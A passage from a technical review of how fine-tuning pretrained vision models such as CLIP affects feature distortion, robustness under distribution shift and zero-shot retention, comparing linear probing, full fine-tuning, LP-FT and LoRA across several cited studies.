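They tested the idea on synthetic data with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. That is too few examples to determine the encoder's 10,500 weights, so fine-tuning can do damage even though the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. To measure distortion, they refitted the head on the old task, much as Mukhoti and colleagues do to measure concept forgetting. LP-FT distorted the features about as much as full fine-tuning did. Setting the encoder's learning rate 1,000 times lower than the head's caused almost no distortion, but training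 took many more epochs.

LP-FT's test error was lowest at epoch 160 of 5,000, so early stopping would have given a better model, but one that had not learned the new feature. LP-FT partly learned that feature later, but by then the old features had shifted enough to make the predictions worse overall, even though the shift was very small (a cosine similarity of about 0.997 to the original directions).

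None of these experiments used a real vision model. In a second test, on a toy network that had actually been pretrained, LP-FT distorted the features less than full fine-tuning did. Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT changed the features of real image networks 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning did. The equal distortion in the first test is therefore not a general rule, though it might appear on tasks that need new features if the second stage runs long enough. One could check this by running LP-FT on satellite images for many epochs and regularly fitting a new probe on an unrelated task. If the ReLU model is a good guide, the probe's accuracy should keep falling, but much less with a far lower learning rate for the encoder.

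### Four regimes in diagonal networks

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies how the sizes of the layers before pretraining affect fine-tuning. The linear theory cannot represent this effect because it standardises the pretrained encoder to have orthonormal rows.

They use diagonal linear networks, in which each input number has its own hidden weights and no hidden unit combines inputs. The prediction is β·x, with

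β_d = v⁺_d w⁺_d − v⁻_d w⁻_d

for input number d. The w's are the encoder and the v's are the head. The two products let the network start at β = 0 without getting stuck there. After pretraining, the encoder keeps its size, the head restarts at a chosen size γ, and the network's output restarts at zero. Two more numbers describe the weights before pretraining. The absolute scale c measures how large they are overall, and the relative scale λ runs from −1, where the head dominates, to 1, where the encoder does.

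Many values of β fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that training picks the one with the lowest total penalty, where each coefficient β_d has a penalty that depends on

√k_d = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β̂_d/c)²)) + γ²

and β̂_d is the coefficient from pretraining. The penalty grows like the square of β_d while β_d is small compared with √k_d, and roughly in proportion to β_d once it is much larger. A large √k_d makes a coefficient cheap to use, and inputs that mattered in pretraining have a larger √k_d.

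For example, suppose that c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, and that fine-tuning needs a coefficient of 3.16 on some input. The penalty is 0.74 if the input's coefficient after pretraining was the same size, and 11.2, about 15 times as large, if it was zero. With λ = −0.99, the penalties are 6.8 and 18.4, so the second is less than three times the first. Fine-tuning is therefore less biased toward reusing inputs from pretraining when the network's encoder was relatively small before pretraining.

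The penalty can favour inputs that mattered in pretraining or solutions with few nonzero coefficients. Anguita and colleagues show that it cannot fully favour both, which gives three extreme regimes and one in between. They call training "lazy" if the features stay nearly fixed and "rich" if the network learns features.

| Regime | Penalty | When it arises | Task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Sum of \|β_d\| | λ near −1, small γ | Needs a few new inputs |
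| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Sum of β_d²/\|β̂_d\| | Small c, λ near 1 | Needs the same inputs as pretraining |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Sum of β_d² | Large c or large γ | None in particular, since pretraining doesn't help |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | In between | Small c and γ, intermediate λ | Needs some of the pretraining inputs |

In this model, fine-tuning should preserve all the features if the task needs the same inputs as pretraining, but some change to the features helps if the task needs only a few of those inputs. When pretraining is imperfect, a negative λ can help even if the inputs are all the same, because it lets fine-tuning correct errors from pretraining.

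Anguita and colleagues tested the predictions on real images. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the individual scales did not rank consistently. The benefit also appeared with a different optimizer, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and when they fine-tuned on images of house numbers. After fine-tuning, the final layer's features used fewer dimensions, and nearly all of these came from the pretrained features, as the theory predicts for the intermediate regime.

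These tests measured accuracy only on the new task. A network in the intermediate regime drops dimensions that the new task doesn't need but that other tasks might rely on, so the regime that is best for the new task might narrow zero-shot ability. The finding is also of limited use to someone who downloads CLIP, because the relative scale of the layers was set before pretraining.

### Whether a large head protects the features

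In their kernel account, Tomihari and Sato regard a large head as protective because the encoder then changes less. In the diagonal model, however, a large head leads to the regime in which pretraining doesn't help.

Both conclusions come from the same effect. When the head is large, almost all of the change in the scores comes from tiny changes in the encoder rather than from updates to the head, which use the pretrained features directly. In Tomihari and Sato's measurements on one small text dataset, the encoder contributed about 20% of the total change with a random head and nearly 100% with a probed one.

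LP-FT may still keep the benefit of pretraining because its second stage starts from predictions that already use the pretrained features, while the diagonal network restarts from zero. Also, the kernel K in a deep network, unlike in a diagonal one, depends on the pretrained weights, so changes made through the encoder can still draw on pretraining.

An experiment could compare the theories by multiplying a probed head by various factors before fine-tuning a vision model. In the linear theory with good features, scaling the head up or down raises the lower bound on OOD error. The kernel account predicts that features move less with a larger head, and the diagonal model predicts better results with a smaller one when the task needs only some of the pretrained features. Anguita and colleagues found that shrinking the ResNet's final layer before fine-tuning improved accuracy at intermediate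 sample sizes, but they did not test the model on shifted images or other tasks.

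## Comparisons of fine-tuning and linear probing under distribution shift

The linear theory predicts that linear probing beats full fine-tuning on OOD images if the pretrained features are good and the OOD images differ enough from the training images. Kumar and colleagues tested this with real networks on ten distribution shifts, and probing did better on eight of them. In later comparisons with other networks and datasets, sometimes probing did better and sometimes fine-tuning did. The theory's conditions explain only some of the disagreement.

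### The ten shifts

The ten tests use six training sets. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on STL, a separate dataset that shares nine of its ten classes, and on CIFAR-10.1, which was collected in nearly the same way as the original. Living-17 and Entity-30 group ImageNet's classes into broader categories, and their training and OOD images show different members of each category. In Living-17, for example, the training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the OOD images show brown bears and polar bears. For DomainNet, the networks learned from sketches of 40 kinds of object and were tested on photographs, paintings and clip art of the same kinds. For the satellite test, they learned from images of North America and were tested on images of Africa and Europe. In the other four tests, networks trained on ImageNet were tested on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and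 ImageNet Sketch.

Because the theory requires good features, Kumar and colleagues picked encoders whose pretraining suited the task. For CIFAR-10, Living-17 and Entity-30, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that needs no labels. For the satellite task, they used an encoder pretrained in a similar way on unlabelled satellite images. They used CLIP's ResNet-50 for DomainNet and CLIP's ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other), for ImageNet.

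For fine-tuning, they tried six learning rates with three runs each, and chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on held-out ID images. They chose the probe's regularisation the same way. On ImageNet, where training takes a lot of compute, they tried three learning rates with one run each. They used the OOD images only for the final test, so they tuned both methods as someone without labels from the shifted distribution would have to.

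In distribution, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and probing 82.9%. Out of distribution, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and probing 66.2%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fine-tuned (%) | Probed (%) | Probing's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, paintings, clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
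| ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
| Satellite, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
| Living-17 | Other animals, same categories | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| Entity-30 | Other members, same categories | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |

Linear probing's average lead of 7 points comes mostly from the first three rows, all of which use CLIP. Over the other seven tests, its average lead is little more than one point. The satellite result is also less certain than it looks, because the fine-tuned accuracy has a margin of error of 3.5 points.

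On DomainNet, which has the largest gap, linear probing was more accurate than fine-tuning even on new sketches, the ID test data (89.4% to 84.5%), so the result does not really show a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, at about 20,000 images, was too small for fine-tuning. The ImageNet shifts are better evidence of a trade-off, since fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate than probing on ImageNet but 18 points less accurate on ImageNet-R.

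In the ImageNet set-up, Kumar and colleagues trained the fine-tuned network on randomly cropped and flipped images but the probe on plain ones, which could have favoured probing. When they fine-tuned without cropping and flipping, accuracy fell both in and out of distribution, so these alterations don't explain fine-tuning's deficit.

### Where fine-tuning wins

Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two test sets designed to replicate the original ones. The theory allows for this, because it predicts harm only in directions that the training data miss. The baseline for effective robustness gives a more exact account. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted the line for CIFAR-10.1 as

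logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.832 × logit(ID accuracy) − 0.474

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The fine-tuned network had 97.3% ID accuracy and the probed one 91.8%. From these figures alone, the line predicts 92.5% and 82.3% on CIFAR-10.1, and the actual results were 92.3% and 82.7%. Fine-tuning's lead of almost 10 points therefore comes from its being a better CIFAR-10 classifier, and neither method has any noticeable effective robustness on this shift.

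Fine-tuning can also outperform linear probing under a large shift if the features are weaker. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with a MoCo-v1 encoder that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then reached 71% on the OOD animals and probing 66%. Compared with the MoCo-v2 results, accuracy fell by about 16 points for probing and about 7 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can correct some of the faults in the features, whereas a probe has to use them unchanged.

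In a larger comparison, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found the same on DomainNet, where probing had done best for Kumar and colleagues. They used seven methods to adapt a ViT-Base, pretrained on the 14 million labelled images of ImageNet-21k, to each of DomainNet's six styles in turn, and tested it on the other styles. Full fine-tuning had the highest OOD score, averaging 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%. Five methods that train only a small set of weights inside the encoder did about as well as full fine-tuning. OOD accuracy rose early in training, then levelled off and declined slightly at the end.

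The pretraining data may account for much of the reversal. CLIP's training images included many sketches as well as photographs. Kumar and colleagues had already written that ImageNet pretraining gives poor features for DomainNet, and that they would not necessarily expect linear probing to outperform fine-tuning with those features. The two experiments also chose the final model differently. Li and colleagues report the peak OOD score during training, so their fine-tuning results exclude any later decline, while Kumar and colleagues used ID accuracy to decide when to stop training.

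Linear probing may do worse with a poorly matched encoder partly because the probe usually reads the encoder's last layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) compares probes at many points inside pretrained vision transformers and finds that the final layers get worse as the new data differ more from the pretraining data, while intermediate layers decline less. When the difference is large, the best features come from inside the feedforward part of an intermediate layer. A frozen encoder can therefore contain better features than the standard probe uses, and a probe placed elsewhere might match or beat fine-tuning in some cases where fine-tuning now wins. Li and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether it would, because they trained only the final classification layer.

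### Probing first, then fine-tuning

LP-FT had the highest average accuracy in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, at 85.7% in distribution and 68.9% out of distribution (OOD). It outperformed full fine-tuning on all ten OOD tests. It was clearly more accurate than linear probing on some of these tests and roughly matched it on others, such as Entity-30 (62.3% against 63.2% for probing). Across the four ImageNet shifts, LP-FT averaged about 60.5%, compared with 58.1% for probing and 48.1% for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better only on the in-distribution test of new North American satellite images, where it scored 56.5% against 51.8% for LP-FT.

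The most informative result is on STL, where LP-FT reached 90.7%, against 85.1% for probing and 82.4% for full fine-tuning. Training the encoder on CIFAR-10 therefore improved the features for STL when the head was well initialized. LP-FT also beat fine-tuning on STL, by 90.2% to 81.8%, when Kumar and colleagues picked checkpoints of both methods with exactly 97.2% on CIFAR-10, so better ID accuracy cannot explain the gap.

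With stronger features, the second stage can cost some accuracy, as it does in the linear model when probing's predictions are already high enough. Kumar and colleagues reran Living-17 with two CLIP encoders:

| Encoder | Method | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Probing | 94.7 | 78.6 |
| | Fine-tuning | 94.7 | 67.3 |
| | LP-FT | 95.6 | 77.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Probing | 97.5 | 87.6 |
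| | Fine-tuning | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| | LP-FT | 98.0 | 86.1 |

LP-FT recovers most of what fine-tuning loses but stays about 1.5 points behind probing. When the stopping point was chosen on OOD images instead, LP-FT and probing both scored about 88% with the ViT-B/16.

It is hard to say how much of LP-FT's advantage comes from the probed head, because LP-FT also used lower learning rates. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried rates between 0.0001 and 0.001 for full fine-tuning, but between 0.00001 and 0.0001 for the second stage of LP-FT. They chose the lower range because lower rates had worked best for LP-FT on the other datasets. A good head may make a low rate sufficient, but a low rate alone should also keep the features closer to their pretrained values. Separating the two effects would require comparing random and probed heads at the same rates on OOD images.

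### Testing the explanation

The linear theory implies that training for too long does not explain fine-tuning's poor OOD results, since the theory's lower bound on the error holds throughout training. To test this, Kumar and colleagues used OOD accuracy to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning and the regularisation for linear probing. Fine-tuning's OOD accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 61.3%, while probing's rose from 66.2% to 67.1%.

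Two datasets differed from the average, though. Fine-tuning overtook probing on the satellite images, 40.2% to 37.1%, and nearly caught up on STL, 86.0% to 86.5%. Much of its original deficit on these datasets came from using ID images to choose the model. The satellite features may also be too weak for the theory to apply, since even the fine-tuned network got only 56.5% of new North American images right. The choice of images for model selection made little or no difference to the gap on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

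Kumar and colleagues also measured feature distortion more directly, by averaging the distance between each test image's features before and after fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning on Living-17, the ID features moved by 0.0188 and the OOD features by 0.0167. With LP-FT they moved about a seventeenth as far, by 0.0011 and 0.0009. Across five datasets and both methods, ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was full fine-tuning on satellite images, where the OOD features moved 15% further.

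Fine-tuning moved the OOD features less than the ID features, which fits the theory, but the size of the difference doesn't fit well. In the linear model, features in directions absent from the training data do not move at all. The OOD features moved only 11% less than the ID features on Living-17, and 23% less on DomainNet, where the shift is much larger.

Distance is also an imperfect measure of distortion. It would be large even if fine-tuning merely rotated all the features together, which a matching head could undo. Two averages can be similar even when the features of different images moved differently. The measurements support the claim that a random head makes the features move much more, but they don't establish that the small ID-OOD difference causes the lost accuracy.

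### Freezing the encoder does not keep all the robustness

Probing is the best that a frozen encoder can do with a head fitted to ID labels, but CLIP has another head, made from text. Radford and colleagues had found that replacing it with a trained head lowered accuracy on most shifted versions of ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues set out the same comparison for the five standard test sets, using CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, a larger transformer:

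| Head | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Shift average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From text | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 70.0 | 77.2 | 73.3 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 | 71.8 |

The average accuracy under distribution shift fell from 73.3% to 71.8%, although both rows use the same features. The head trained on ImageNet labels relies on whatever separates the classes in ImageNet photographs, and some of that is less useful for sketches and sculptures.

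Effective robustness also fell on ImageNetV2, from 5.9 points to about 0.1, even though accuracy rose by 5.8 points. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for this shift predicts 64.2% for an ordinary model with the text head's ImageNet accuracy and 75.8% for one with the trained head's. Having less room for improvement at high accuracy explains only a small part of the fall. If the trained head had kept the text head's advantage in log-odds, it would have scored about 80% on ImageNetV2 instead of 75.9%.

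For CLIP, then, the comparison with probing understates how much robustness a model can lose through adaptation. Probing's 7-point average lead in the ten-shift experiment measures only how much worse full fine-tuning is than probing, which may have lost some robustness too.

### How robustness fades during training

Andreassen and colleagues tracked effective robustness throughout fine-tuning. Most of their networks were Big Transfer models, which are ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT, a Google collection of 300 million labelled images. They fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and tested them after every epoch on replicated or shifted test sets with the same classes.

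Effective robustness peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then faded. As it faded, both ID and OOD accuracy kept rising, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline predicts. By the end, effective robustness had disappeared on ImageNetV2, while some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights had almost no effective robustness at any point.

This finding is weaker than the one in the ten-shift experiment, where fine-tuning left the network less accurate on most shifts than a linear probe trained on the same data. Its cause also seems at least partly different, because the rise and fall appeared even when Andreassen and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the last layer. CLIP likewise lost effective robustness when it got a trained head.

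High effective robustness does not require CLIP's text training. Andreassen and colleagues matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand and tested a JFT model on ImageNet without fine-tuning. It was about 5 points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but had as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2. More pretraining data raised peak effective robustness, up to a limit. Adding a round of ImageNet training before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about one point.

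The robust networks also got some images right that ordinary models got wrong. Andreassen and colleagues took the 4.8% of ImageNet test images that every ordinary model in their collection had misclassified. A JFT model correctly classified 10% of these, or 237 images from 198 classes, and the researchers saw no pattern among them. After full fine-tuning, this model's predictions agreed with those of ordinary models about as much as ordinary models agreed with each other.

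Andreassen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned networks lose robustness because they forget their pretraining. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the training kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1. Keeping the pretrained head or varying the difficulty of the training images over time also failed to preserve robustness at high accuracy. The result with mixed-in ImageNet images is evidence that losing accuracy on other tasks and losing robustness under shift are separate problems, although it covers only one small network and one mild shift.

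### With few labelled images

Most of these comparisons use at least 20,000 labelled images. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) examines smaller training sets drawn from ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon. The ImageNet sets have between 1 and about 13 images per class. iWildCam contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras, and its OOD test uses different cameras from those in training. Camelyon contains images of tissue samples with or without tumours, and its OOD test uses samples from a different hospital.

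Replacing CLIP's text head with one trained on the few available labels cut OOD accuracy by more than half, even though the encoder stayed frozen. With the text head, ViT-B/16 scored 67.9% on ImageNet and averaged 57.4% on the five shifted sets. The trained head averaged 50.8% and 27.5%, respectively.

The text head helped little on the other two datasets. It scored 51.6% on Camelyon's OOD images, where guessing gives 50%. With a trained head, CLIP reached 77.3%, well below the 84.3% reached by DINO, which was pretrained without labels on ImageNet alone. DINO also scored slightly higher on the animal images. Whether features are good in the theory's sense therefore depends on the task, and a model's general reputation is a poor guide to whether linear probing will work.

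Singh and colleagues also compared LP-FT with a frozen encoder in these small-data settings, using MSN, another model pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images:

- On ImageNet, LP-FT improved robustness with 1 or 5 images per class but not with 13.
- On iWildCam, LP-FT and the other methods they tried often raised OOD accuracy, but by no more than the gain in ID accuracy predicts.
- On Camelyon, none of the methods improved OOD accuracy with 7,500 images per class. With the full set of about 300,000 images, LP-FT did, by 7.5 points.

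Averaging CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning was the only method that helped on all three datasets at nearly every size. Effective robustness means little on Camelyon because ID accuracy explains only half of the variation in OOD accuracy there, so plain OOD accuracy is the better guide.

### With more pretraining data

Kumar and colleagues expected the gap between probing and fine-tuning to grow as pretrained features improve. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, compared encoders pretrained on anything from ImageNet to LAION-2B, a set of two billion images with captions. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, consists of eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including drawings, cartoons and digitally corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a model on one of these, measured the change in its average accuracy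 on the other seven, and repeated this for each of the eight. The table gives the mean change in percentage points for a ViT-B/16:

| Pretraining data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-21k | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data (400 million) | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 |
| LAION-2B | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 |

The first two models also had stronger data augmentation in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model averaged 60% on the eight datasets and the ImageNet model 42%. Fine-tuning reversed the order, leaving the LAION-2B model at about 22% and the ImageNet model at 43%. With linear probing, the LAION-2B model stayed far ahead.

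Probing doesn't always outperform fine-tuning on this benchmark either. Full fine-tuning did better for the ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet, and it harmed two ResNets with the same pretraining data less than probing did. For the ResNet-50, the average change was −5.2 points with fine-tuning and −11.2 with probing.

The theory's main mechanism cannot explain the collapse of the two CLIP models, although the collapse resembles the predicted growth of the gap. Hwang and colleagues had already trained every model on ImageNet and kept its classifier, so the head started out well matched to both the encoder and the classes. LP-FT may have barely helped because it is meant to create a match that already existed. A well-matched head does not prevent damage if the new images still produce large errors or if each training step changes the weights too much.

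The amount of pretraining data seems to matter in itself. Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models with the same ViT-B/32 architecture and text heads but different amounts of pretraining data. The average loss was 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion. Training on ordinary photographs from ImageNet's validation set produced a similar collapse, so the style of the new images was not the cause. Overfitting doesn't seem to explain it either, because the CLIP models learned the new data more slowly than the ImageNet-21k model did and lost robustness early in training.

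Hwang and colleagues then compared the models' internal features with centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that, unlike plain distance, ignores rotations. The two CLIP models had changed more than the others, especially in the earlier layers. Fine-tuning had therefore altered the relations between images throughout the network.

The size of the fine-tuning set had a large effect. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION-2B model on only a few ImageNet images per class, accuracy fell on both the shifted sets and ImageNet's own validation images. In the ten-shift experiment, by contrast, ID accuracy usually rose while robustness fell. The drop on ImageNet itself means that fine-tuning on so few images adapted the model poorly in general, beyond making it less robust. The main experiments used a learning rate of 0.001 for every model, but Hwang and colleagues report that robustness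 also falls at a much lower rate.

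## Tests of fine-tuned CLIP models on tasks they were not tuned for

The comparisons under distribution shift used the same classes as the fine-tuning task. No one can fully measure what CLIP loses on other tasks, because its training pairs are private and there is no list of what the model could do before fine-tuning. Researchers instead sample its abilities by testing it on selected labelled datasets before and after fine-tuning.

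### Losses measured with new probes

Mukhoti and colleagues define the change in what an encoder can do on a dataset D as

Δ_LP(D) = A_LP(fine-tuned encoder, D) − A_LP(pretrained encoder, D)

where A_LP is the test accuracy of a linear probe trained on D. A negative value is concept forgetting. A positive value means that training on one task improved the features for another.

They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 separately on ten datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Stanford Cars, DTD (textures), GTSRB (German traffic signs), EuroSAT and RESISC45 (both overhead images), MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). After each run, they used linear probes to test the image encoder on the other nine. All six methods they compared train the whole image encoder. Two also train the text encoder, one with CLIP's contrastive loss and the other with cross-entropy. The other four start with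 a classification head initialized from text embeddings or from a linear probe, with or without a penalty on the squared distance between the encoder's weights and their pretrained values.

The table gives the average Δ_LP in percentage points for three of the fine-tuning tasks, and the mean over all ten:

| Method | EuroSAT | SVHN | ImageNet | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both encoders, contrastive loss | −6.7 | −10.7 | −1.6 | −5.1 |
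| Both encoders, cross-entropy | −5.4 | −10.4 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Text head | −5.7 | −11.1 | −1.3 | −4.4 |
| Probed head (LP-FT) | −3.8 | −8.7 | −0.9 | −2.6 |
| Text head, weight penalty | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Probed head, weight penalty | −0.9 | −2.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

On EuroSAT, all six methods ended between 98.2% and 98.9%, so accuracy on the new task does not indicate how much a model has forgotten. During fine-tuning on EuroSAT, probe accuracy on the other datasets was almost always below the pretrained level. The one exception was textures, where the method with both a probed head and a weight penalty was above that level for most of training. On the other datasets, that method lost accuracy early but later regained most of it.

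Starting from a probed head instead of a text head reduced forgetting on all ten fine-tuning tasks, with or without the penalty on weight changes, as the linear theory would suggest. The penalty reduced forgetting more than the probed head did, but it somewhat lowered accuracy on the new task. On traffic signs, for example, LP-FT reached 98.5% without the penalty and 95.0% with it. Mukhoti and colleagues' own method, which penalises changes in the features instead of the weights, avoided most of that loss.

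The choice of fine-tuning task mattered as much as the method. Fine-tuning on house numbers (SVHN) did the most damage, followed by handwritten digits. ImageNet did little, even though it has 17 times as many training images as SVHN. Variety in the training images may protect the features, because a network trained only on digits can classify them without features for other objects. Variety can't be the whole explanation, since Stanford Cars is also narrow and did little harm, perhaps because it has only 8,144 training images.

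These averages also depend on which datasets they include. For the LP-FT model tuned on ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues report an average change of −0.9 over seven other datasets in one table and −2.2 over five of those seven in another. The two missing datasets are Stanford Cars and MNIST, so the probes on these must have gained an average of more than 2 points. Fine-tuning on ImageNet therefore improved the features for some tasks and damaged them for others, and the gains offset much of the damage in the seven-dataset average.

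The smaller set of five tests was used to compare encoders, all fine-tuned on ImageNet. With LP-FT, CLIP's ResNet-50 lost 3.4 points, its ViT-B/16 lost 1.7 and its ViT-L/14 lost 1.5. DINOv2 and MAE, which were pretrained on images alone, also forgot. DINOv2 lost 1.9 points with a ViT-B and 1.4 with a ViT-L, and MAE lost 4.4 and 3.6. Forgetting can therefore occur without an image encoder losing alignment with a text encoder. Within each family, larger models forgot less.

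### Zero-shot retention and the learning rate

Xia used much smaller training sets and measured zero-shot retention instead of probe accuracy. In the main experiments, Xia adapted a ViT-B/32 to EuroSAT and Oxford-IIIT Pets using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of them. Xia ran each method at four learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.0001, with three random seeds per setting. Each run lasted six epochs and used AdamW with a frozen text encoder. After settling on an analysis, Xia repeated the experiments on DTD and GTSRB to check the conclusions.

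For each dataset and method, Xia chose the learning rate by accuracy on held-out images of the new task, as someone who cared only about that task would:

| New task | Method | Accuracy on it (%) | CIFAR-100 retention (%) | Food-101 retention (%) | ImageNet-R retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full | 97.2 | 41.2 | 83.6 | 73.7 |
| | LoRA | 95.2 | 86.4 | 99.0 | 97.2 |
| Pets | Full | 88.3 | 21.8 | 39.7 | 29.4 |
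| | LoRA | 89.9 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| DTD | Full | 71.8 | 21.4 | 33.8 | 38.4 |
| | LoRA | 71.2 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 85.5 |
| GTSRB | Full | 94.6 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| | LoRA | 80.8 | 67.2 | 97.6 | 95.7 |

On the first three tasks, the two methods differ by about two points or less in accuracy, and LoRA retains far more. The traffic-sign comparison is less fair because LoRA also learned much less on that task.

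Fine-tuning on pets probably has the worst trade-off in the table, because CLIP is already good at classifying pets. *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports 89.0% zero-shot accuracy on pets for ViT-B/16, a version of this model that divides images into smaller patches. Full fine-tuning on 1,480 pet photographs may therefore have improved accuracy on pets little or not at all, while the model lost more than three quarters of its CIFAR-100 accuracy.

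Retention depends heavily on the learning rate. After full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, CLIP retained 55.0% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy at the lowest rate and 3.7% at the highest, where accuracy fell from 61.3% to about 2.3%. Guessing among the hundred classes would give 1%. Retention also fell steadily as the rate rose for full fine-tuning on pets and for LoRA on EuroSAT, but for LoRA on pets it stayed between 97.7% and 100.8% at every rate.

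CLIP lost 59% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy when fully fine-tuned on EuroSAT satellite images, but that figure applies to only one learning rate and one training schedule. It still lost 45% at the lowest learning rate, and no setting in this grid avoided a loss. Linear probing preserved all of the CIFAR-100 accuracy because it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, but it reached only 85.1% on EuroSAT.

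The losses here look much larger than in Mukhoti and colleagues' benchmark, where probe scores on other datasets fell by about 6 points after ordinary fine-tuning on EuroSAT. The studies used different measures, test tasks and training set-ups, any of which could contribute to the gap.

### Predicting the loss from unlabelled images

Measuring retention requires a labelled dataset for each ability of interest. Xia looked for a warning sign that requires only unlabelled images of the new task, which anyone fine-tuning a model already has. The best one was centered kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity measure that Hwang and colleagues had used.

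To compute it, take a few hundred images and centre their features, so that each feature averages zero over the images. The dot products between the features of every pair of images form a table K for the pretrained model, and a second table L for the fine-tuned one. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if the two tables are the same up to scale. Suppose a layer has a single feature, with values 1, 0 and −1 for three images. If fine-tuning doubles these values or flips their signs, CKA stays at 1, because the images keep their relations to each other. If the values become 1, 1 and −2, the feature no longer distinguishes the first two images, and CKA drops to 0.75. Xia computed CKA for each of the encoder's 12 blocks and averaged the results.

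Over the 48 runs on EuroSAT and pets, the rank correlation between CKA and CIFAR-100 retention was 0.960, where 1 means that both put the runs in the same order. CKA measured after the first of the six epochs predicted final retention about as well, at 0.959. Zero-shot accuracy on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images, measured at the same point, was only a slightly better predictor, at 0.967. On the textures and traffic signs Xia had held back, the correlation was 0.952 at the end of training and 0.938 after one epoch.

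CKA works so early because the ranking of the runs barely changes afterwards. The warm-up is short, so the learning rate is close to its peak during the first epoch, and the typical run made 40% of its total weight change in that first sixth of training. A longer warm-up might weaken this early signal.

Xia measured CKA on images of the new task and used it to predict losses on other images. It is not obvious that this should work, because in the linear model, features outside the span of the training data stay fixed however much the others change. In CLIP, the features of the two sets of images change together closely enough for the prediction to work.

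Xia had originally hypothesized that aggressive fine-tuning concentrates the network's attention on fewer parts of the image, and that this concentration tracks forgetting. The prediction failed when Xia pooled the runs, with a correlation of only 0.36. Whether attention spreads or narrows seems to depend mostly on the task. It usually spread for satellite images, where the whole picture matters, and narrowed for pets. Xia then predicted that attention would spread for textures and narrow for traffic signs, and in the later layers it did in 15 of 16 settings.

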